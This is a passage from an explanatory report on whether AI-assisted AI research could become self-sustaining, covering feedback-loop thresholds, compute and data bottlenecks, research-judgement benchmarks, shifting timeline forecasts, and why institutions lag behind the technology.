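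Over 16 points, the threshold is exp(16/6.5), or about a 12-fold rise in research effort. Anthropic employees reported a speedup of about that size in October's Slack polls about the company's best internal model. This does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, because faster staff are only one part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a 12-fold labour uplift without extra chips raises research effort by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Without extra chips, a 12-fold rise in effort would take a labour uplift of nearly 140-fold.

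The threshold also rises with the model's score. If the internal model were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research effort would have to be 22 times as high.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in k. If AI was no help over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain in effort came over the last 8, the gain per point over those last 8 would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think k probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

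The return to research is also uncertain. The paper collects estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to 10-fold for the whole training process. The study that found 1.5-fold gains for small models found 2.5-fold gains for the largest ones, so the table starts at 2.5-fold. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters if research effort triples each year and c stays at 6.5.

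| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a fourfold rise in research effort would be more than enough, reversing the paper's conclusion. But a fourfold *labour* uplift only doubles research effort when labour counts for half, and doubling falls short in every row. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year since laboratories began running large numbers of agents, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The acceleration most likely cannot sustain itself yet, but the margin is much less certain than comparing 9 with 15 per cent suggests.

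### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop depends only on AI getting better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind, which helps with algorithms, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. So algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew only slowly.

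For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it. Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, but each one per cent gain in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. Subtracting this 0.3 from the total leaves 0.9 for broad capability. Progress in most kinds of work would then fade even as progress in algorithms accelerated.

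This could happen if scaling up today's methods were enough to beat people at optimising algorithms, while other kinds of work needed data developers lacked. Small models show limited transfer from mathematics to open-ended conversation, which makes this scenario more plausible.

The line between narrow and broad acceleration would be blurry. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to most work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and software. Cunningham and colleagues imagine old mathematical puzzles being solved and computational chemistry producing new materials while messier fields move slowly. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

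Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. Suppose a training run spends half of its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent of the original, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5 per cent. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the first process too. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

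### The loop through revenue and investment

The calculations so far hold the supply of chips and data fixed, but revenue from better models pays for more of both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

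In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The 5 per cent is a modest assumption, but the full automation of software research is a large one, so the result describes what might follow automation and doesn't help to predict when automation will come.

To include the economic loop, Cunningham and colleagues add two terms to their condition, one for spending on training compute and data and one for spending on research compute. The acceleration sustains itself if these terms and the core loop add up to more than 1. With the generous figure of 9 per cent per ECI point, the core loop contributes 0.56, so the economic terms would have to total more than 0.44.

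That may not be hard for a single company. If all of it came through training compute, each ECI point would have to raise the company's chip budget by about 7 per cent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and one company can buy more chips without greatly affecting their price. However, investors pay for most of the leading laboratories' spending, so the loop currently depends more on investors' expectations than on customers' payments.

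The loop through the whole economy looks much weaker than the loop through algorithms, and it would also be slower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### The software intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the opposite case, in which the stock of chips stops growing. It assumes that AI can do every task in AI research. A company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up immediately.

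Whether progress then kept getting faster would depend on the return to research. Doubling the efficiency of AI lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers produce more than one further doubling of efficiency in the time the last doubling took, progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson estimated the return by comparing past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. One analysis found that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the number of words a dollar could buy from models of equal quality had doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because hardware became cheaper. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of 6 months for the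 efficiency of both training and running models. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which would put the return above 1.

Their conclusion depends on language models continuing to improve unusually quickly. Efficiency in image recognition doubled only every 15 or 16 months. Across computing, nearly half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved in decades.

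The apparent disagreement between Eth and Davidson and Cunningham and colleagues arises mostly because they are answering different questions. Eth and Davidson assume full automation, so doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce. At 9 per cent per ECI point, the same doubling currently raises research effort only about 1.5-fold. A software intelligence explosion could therefore be impossible today but still happen once AI could do all the research. Eth and Davidson also measured effort by counting people, while Cunningham and colleagues included experimental compute, which would be scarce if the stock of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson think that better algorithms could get around this shortage by reducing the compute that experiments need.

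Epoch AI calls this inference from past growth rates the conventional model. The model awkwardly treats better AI as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

That paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which it calls capability, from the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, which it calls efficiency. Suppose a model writes excellent code but can't tell which experiments are worth running. Making it ten times as efficient gives researchers more code, but they still have to choose the experiments. Past gains in efficiency are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do the rest of the research.

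### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in the form of a reproduction number. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. In the same way, gains in AI research grow when each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Burtsev's formula is:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a measures how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5 and gains build on one another. If human reviewers can't keep up and χ falls to 0.25, R is 0.75 and the gains die away.

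The speed of research doesn't appear in the formula. More staff and chips make progress faster, but they also make the easy ideas run out faster, so R can stay the same. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether R is above or below 1. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next and how quickly the work gets harder.

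Self-sustaining acceleration could also be hard to notice at first. A gain can't lead to further gains until developers have built it into a new model and put that model to work. If this takes six months and R is 1.1, a small gain grows by at most 21 per cent in a year, which would be very hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

Burtsev also simulated the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI competent at a wide range of tasks, and much more capable superintelligence. Without any feedback, the gap was 72 years. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, cut it to 53 years, and the strongest feedback cut it to less than six months. In another run, R rose slightly above 1 for a while and fell back well before AGI, yet the gap still shrank to 12 years. Burtsev chose most of the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The simulations show that feedback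 can speed up progress a great deal without ever sustaining itself, and that a temporary acceleration can have lasting effects.

Several laboratories together can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 times as much further gain at the same laboratory and 0.3 times as much at the other, because staff change jobs and researchers publish their methods. The combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, although each laboratory alone reaches only 0.8. Estimates based on Anthropic alone, like the 9 per cent figure, could miss this effect.

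### How forecasts have moved

Forecasters have disagreed widely about when AI research will be automated and how much faster progress will then be. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

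The participants also estimated the chance that the pace of progress would triple by 2029 if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. Most participants therefore thought that even AI this capable would probably not cause a tripling. However, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These figures are only suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have understood the questions differently.

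In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance for 2027 at 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Clark's main argument is that AI research consists mostly of engineering, which AI is learning quickly. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code, the best score rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Agents did less well at training small models to score highly on benchmarks. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions trained by people scored 51 per cent. Clark accepts that AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas,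 but he expects it to be able to improve itself more slowly without them. His forecast could come true without a self-sustaining acceleration, since each new system might take longer to build than the last.

Some forecasters expect a much slower path. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives at all, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The experts' median date for AI that could complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2030, which now looks too late. METR's latest 50 per cent horizon is 27 hours. If 80 per cent horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best models can already complete tasks of about 4.5 to 7 hours at that success rate, and less than one more doubling would bring them to eight. AGI is a much broader target, but such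 a large error on the nearer question is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight.

The sharpest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which had previously moved its dates both earlier and later. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of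 the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that the acceleration would probably start to sustain itself in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a great deal. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest reason for the change in their forecasts was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they calculated implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November.

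They used several methods to estimate the new date. One extrapolates how much extra research uplift each ECI point brings, a quantity closely related to k in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. It gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Another extrapolates the labour uplift that staff report, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup. This date deserves the least weight, because it comes from simulations that the same model had treated as very unlikely. It also moves later when Lifland and colleagues require that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

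Other forecasters reacted strongly to METR's assessment. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain unconvinced.

The November forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain number. If METR's lower estimate of the overall speedup, 1.4, is closer to the truth than 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That would be at the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, and a much weaker reason to bring the dates forward.

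## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

The forecasts that AI progress will start to sustain its own acceleration in 2027 assume that nothing weakens the feedback loop before then. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short: human labour, experimental compute, the compute that runs AI agents, training compute and data. Human labour will matter as long as there is some research AI can't do, as Amdahl's law describes. Most of the dispute is about compute.

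### Experimental compute

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for a better training method and enough chips to test one. If its researchers can work out which idea is best by thinking harder, labour can replace compute, and economists call the two substitutes. If they have to test all ten to find out, more thinking is almost no use without more chips, and the two are complements.

Which case applies depends on how predictable the results are. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) pictures all possible designs as a landscape in which height represents quality. If the heights are random, AI won't help, because the only way to learn a design's quality is to test it. If the landscape has a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal by working out which designs to test.

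Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour L and compute K have equal weight, research output is:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function Cotra used, √(K × L). The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

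| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with infinitely many AI researchers would make progress only twice as fast. At 0.83 the inputs are still complements, but Tom Davidson calculates a much higher ceiling, about 30 times as fast, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* That would be an enormous speedup, although even a thousand times the labour would bring only a tenfold one.

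*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee, and the easier it is to replace labour with compute, the larger the shift. With compute measured in raw terms, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. With compute measured by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and compute perfect complements.

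The two estimates disagree because raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, while near-full-size experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chips improved. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured against the falling price of raw compute, that growing share suggests that compute is replacing labor, but measured against the rising price of near-full-size experiments, it suggests that labor cannot replace compute.

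The data can't show which measure is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant for the whole period, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, just within the range for complements.

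If researchers need near-full-size experiments, software alone probably can't sustain the acceleration. It could do so only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would keep speeding up, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. A laboratory that could predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. But researchers already extrapolate from small experiments, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the largest models grew.

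Limited compute could stop the loop even in the middle case, where the elasticity is 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates that the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, above the threshold of 1. But according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, giving compute two-thirds of the weight in research cuts the return by about a factor of three. That would lower even the highest estimate to about 0.6, which is below the threshold.

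Some AI agents use chips far more efficiently than others. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model, and the agents that used more time did not produce models that people rated more highly. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and its model beat those of two agents that used about 1,000. Ten agents are too few to establish much, and the weaker ones may have wasted their chip time. But the result is some evidence that skill can make up for a lack of compute, at least in small experiments.

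Time may be harder to replace. Epoch AI argues that forecasts of explosive growth also need to consider how much research effort can be useful at once. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next can't run both at the same time. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this with agents that make AI software run faster. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total chip time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four of whole systems.

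### Training scale

Many improvements in algorithms have their full effect only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed well-known innovations from it and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

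Most of the remaining gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, its advantage grows to 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

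As long as training runs keep growing, an innovation like the transformer becomes more valuable every year, even if nobody discovers anything new. If training compute stopped growing, that source of progress would disappear. Estimates of the return to research come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may overstate the prospects for a software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers could also miss an innovation as important as the transformer, because a method that excels at large scale might look mediocre in a small test.

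The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so a new kind of training can still bring large gains.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14. They applied this model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would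 be seven years.

These forecasts assume that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. They also use the old seven-month doubling time. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours, so at the recent pace they would reach a month in late 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone, but it could delay later ones.

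### Diminishing returns

AI might run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can only reach the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

λe^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, h is how much picking people have done, and a is how much robots have done. If λ is 0.6, robots working alone can never pick more than 60 per cent of the apples. A second robot doesn't help, because it can reach only the branches the first has already stripped.

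In this model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress, and then the pace falls back to what people can manage. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the loop can still sustain itself, but only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation.

Their examples from early 2026 fit this account well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model, and it found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Most were small adjustments, and Karpathy said they were not yet groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, a single human invention, the Muon optimiser, had cut training time by 21 per cent.

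METR used the same contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people are better value than AI. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. Agents found cheap improvements first and then slowed down, so even the best had a horizon of only about $3,300. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR put the total human effort in the contest at about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was tiny.

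METR tested models no newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and later models may get much further. *Infrathon* used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and its long runs would not have won so often if agents had run out of improvements early. AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a much harder result since then, a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid.

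The apple-picking model allows for this, since it represents better AI models as taller robots. But the evidence for steep diminishing returns mostly describes what one generation of AI models, already out of date, could do.

### Research judgement

Choosing which experiments to run, a skill often called research taste, could remain a human job for longer than coding. Feedback on these choices is slow and expensive, methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, and a bad choice can ruin a costly training run. When Anthropic tested models on choosing next steps, the models rarely improved on a researcher's choice that was already good.

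*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement separately from coding. In eight AI research tasks, a model or human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The study recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches the same score as that attempt in half the chip time has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

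The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. The multiplier matters for the compute bottleneck because halving the number of experiments a researcher needs helps as much as doubling the speed of their chips.

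Thinking can also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, though the confidence interval for the increase in the multiplier included zero.

The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at matching a good human result early, but not at going far beyond it. Going beyond what people have found probably matters more for self-sustaining acceleration.

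Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 official submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, and found no invented components, meaning ones that didn't already exist in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. A few days with one chip may not be enough to invent anything, so these results are weak evidence about whether people are more original than models.

The models did have a clear weakness in interpreting results. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. *TasteVal* also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one worth solving. Choosing problems is the part of research judgement most likely to stay with humans for a while.

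### Data and tasks without a score

Developers could run out of good text to train models on. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by having models generate their own data as they act in simulations and in the real world. But that data still needs grading, and reliable automatic grading is scarce outside mathematics and code.

AI research has a fairly good supply of scores, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how fast a program runs. So a shortage of gradable data is more likely to keep the acceleration narrow than to stop it.

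Scores in AI research are often poor guides to what researchers want. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage.

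Both models lost roughly the same proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. The newer model also used a more sensible method to estimate its score. It often built its own test from public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. The older model mostly tested itself on part of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. If hiding the score halves a model's multiplier and the multiplier doubles every three months, hiding the score is equivalent to a three-month delay.

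### Power, chips and politics

Compute is more likely to slow the feedback loop if the supply of chips stops growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If power shortages, chip shortages or cancelled data centres kept spending flat, it would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Growth would slow further if Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs.

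Cancelling a data centre reduces future growth in compute but leaves existing chips running. A laboratory could also move chips from serving customers to running experiments, but only once. If experiments already used a quarter of its chips, giving them the rest would quadruple experimental compute but leave the company with no chips to earn revenue or train new models.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a slowdown is. Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy, semiconductor supply or regulation could limit computing power and substantially slow algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues consider another thousandfold rise in effective compute credible by the end of the decade, given investment in power generation and very large data centres, but they accept that progress might reach natural limits by then.

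Mowshowitz points out that the laboratories could also choose to halt, or that others could make them. Such a halt could come much sooner than a shortage of ideas, but it depends on politics and can't be forecast from trends in technology.

### Testing whether there is a bottleneck

METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz reports that it found no strong diminishing returns either. The redactions in METR's report keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning.

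METR's finding is compatible with most of the limits above. Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing, so a bottleneck that appears only when that growth stops might not show up within a year. If labour and compute were close to perfect complements, faster researchers would have sped up Anthropic's progress very little unless experimental compute had also grown, and Tadepalli thinks it did. The finding is therefore good evidence against an imminent slowdown, but weak evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

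Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how easily research labour can substitute for compute. One is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. The budgets would have to differ greatly for the results to be informative. With equal weights on compute and labour, a team that lost half its compute would keep 67 per cent of its output if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and 73 per cent if it were 2, a gap far too small to detect among a few teams. A team that lost nine-tenths of its compute would keep 18 per cent or 43 per cent, respectively. Few companies would want to cut their researchers' compute that much, but a month-long trial with a dozen small teams might be affordable.

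Another proposal is to study how improvements change with scale. A laboratory could take the innovations its agents found in small models and test them in models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. If the small tests reliably predicted which innovations worked best in the larger models, researchers would have much less need for near-full-size experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 would look more relevant than their estimate of zero.

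Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. A laboratory could train one model with an old method on new data and another with a new method on old data. If most of the improvement came from the data, the laboratory would need to know how much of that data AI could produce and how much the laboratory had to buy from people.

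## Why do institutions tend to lag behind technology, and does the lag matter?

AI could outpace institutions even if the feedback loop in AI research never sustains itself. Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did until early 2025, it grows 35-fold in that time. If it doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold. A longer time horizon does no harm by itself, so the lag matters only if the new abilities affect people before the law takes effect.

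### Why institutions are slow

Scholars were studying the pacing problem well before today's language models. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Marchant (2011) wrote that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. He described gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and very slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful rules at all.

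Institutions lag partly because their procedures take time. Legislators have to agree on a bill, regulators have to turn it into detailed rules, and courts have to settle what the rules mean. Once passed, a law can stay the same while the facts change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of a US law on ozone pollution. Congress tied the requirements for polluted areas to one particular ozone standard, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Better drafting would have avoided this problem without speeding up the procedures.

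AI rules can go out of date in the same way. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that this could make such thresholds less effective.

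Unresolved older problems also slow lawmakers down. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare these problems to shortcuts in computer code that make every later change harder. AI companies get training data from websites and data brokers, and they reach users through search engines and app stores. Congress never passed laws suited to these markets, so a new AI law has to address those markets too or leave large gaps.

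Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff they need to keep up with the technology, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In addition, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

Even a well-staffed agency would depend on AI companies for information. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and securing their models, but they have more capable systems in-house than outsiders can examine. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't build their own to check.

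Competition can make governments slow on purpose. A company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country with strict rules may lose companies to one without them. Every country might prefer that all countries have strict rules rather than none, yet refuse to go first. More experts and faster procedures would do little to reduce this kind of delay.

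### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Lawmakers also have to know which rules to make. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control": "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

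For example, a city could have restricted cars easily in 1900, when few people could foresee what traffic would do to it. Fifty years later the effects were much clearer, but many people lived in houses they could reach only by car. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct later attempts to control it.

Technology Liberation Front describes the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two need different solutions. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still have to guess which law to pass.

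Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel describes the same dilemma and calls it "serious but not insurmountable". Yoshua Bengio chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

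Waiting for evidence helps less with AI than it did with cars, because the evidence may be out of date when it arrives. METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, for example, tested tools far weaker than today's.

The International AI Safety Report has itself struggled to keep up with AI. When the first edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people were using them every day, and the best time horizon had roughly tripled. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. The second update came out less than six weeks after the first, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

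Policymakers don't always need conclusive evidence to act. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if a suspected danger turned out to be real. The rule is worth having if the chance of that is above 5 per cent. Waiting a year for a better estimate makes sense if the damage is at least several years away, but could be a serious mistake if the damage might come next month. The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence is therefore much less difficult if AI takes a long time to affect the world.

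### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best case that institutions have more time to adapt than benchmark scores suggest. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it.

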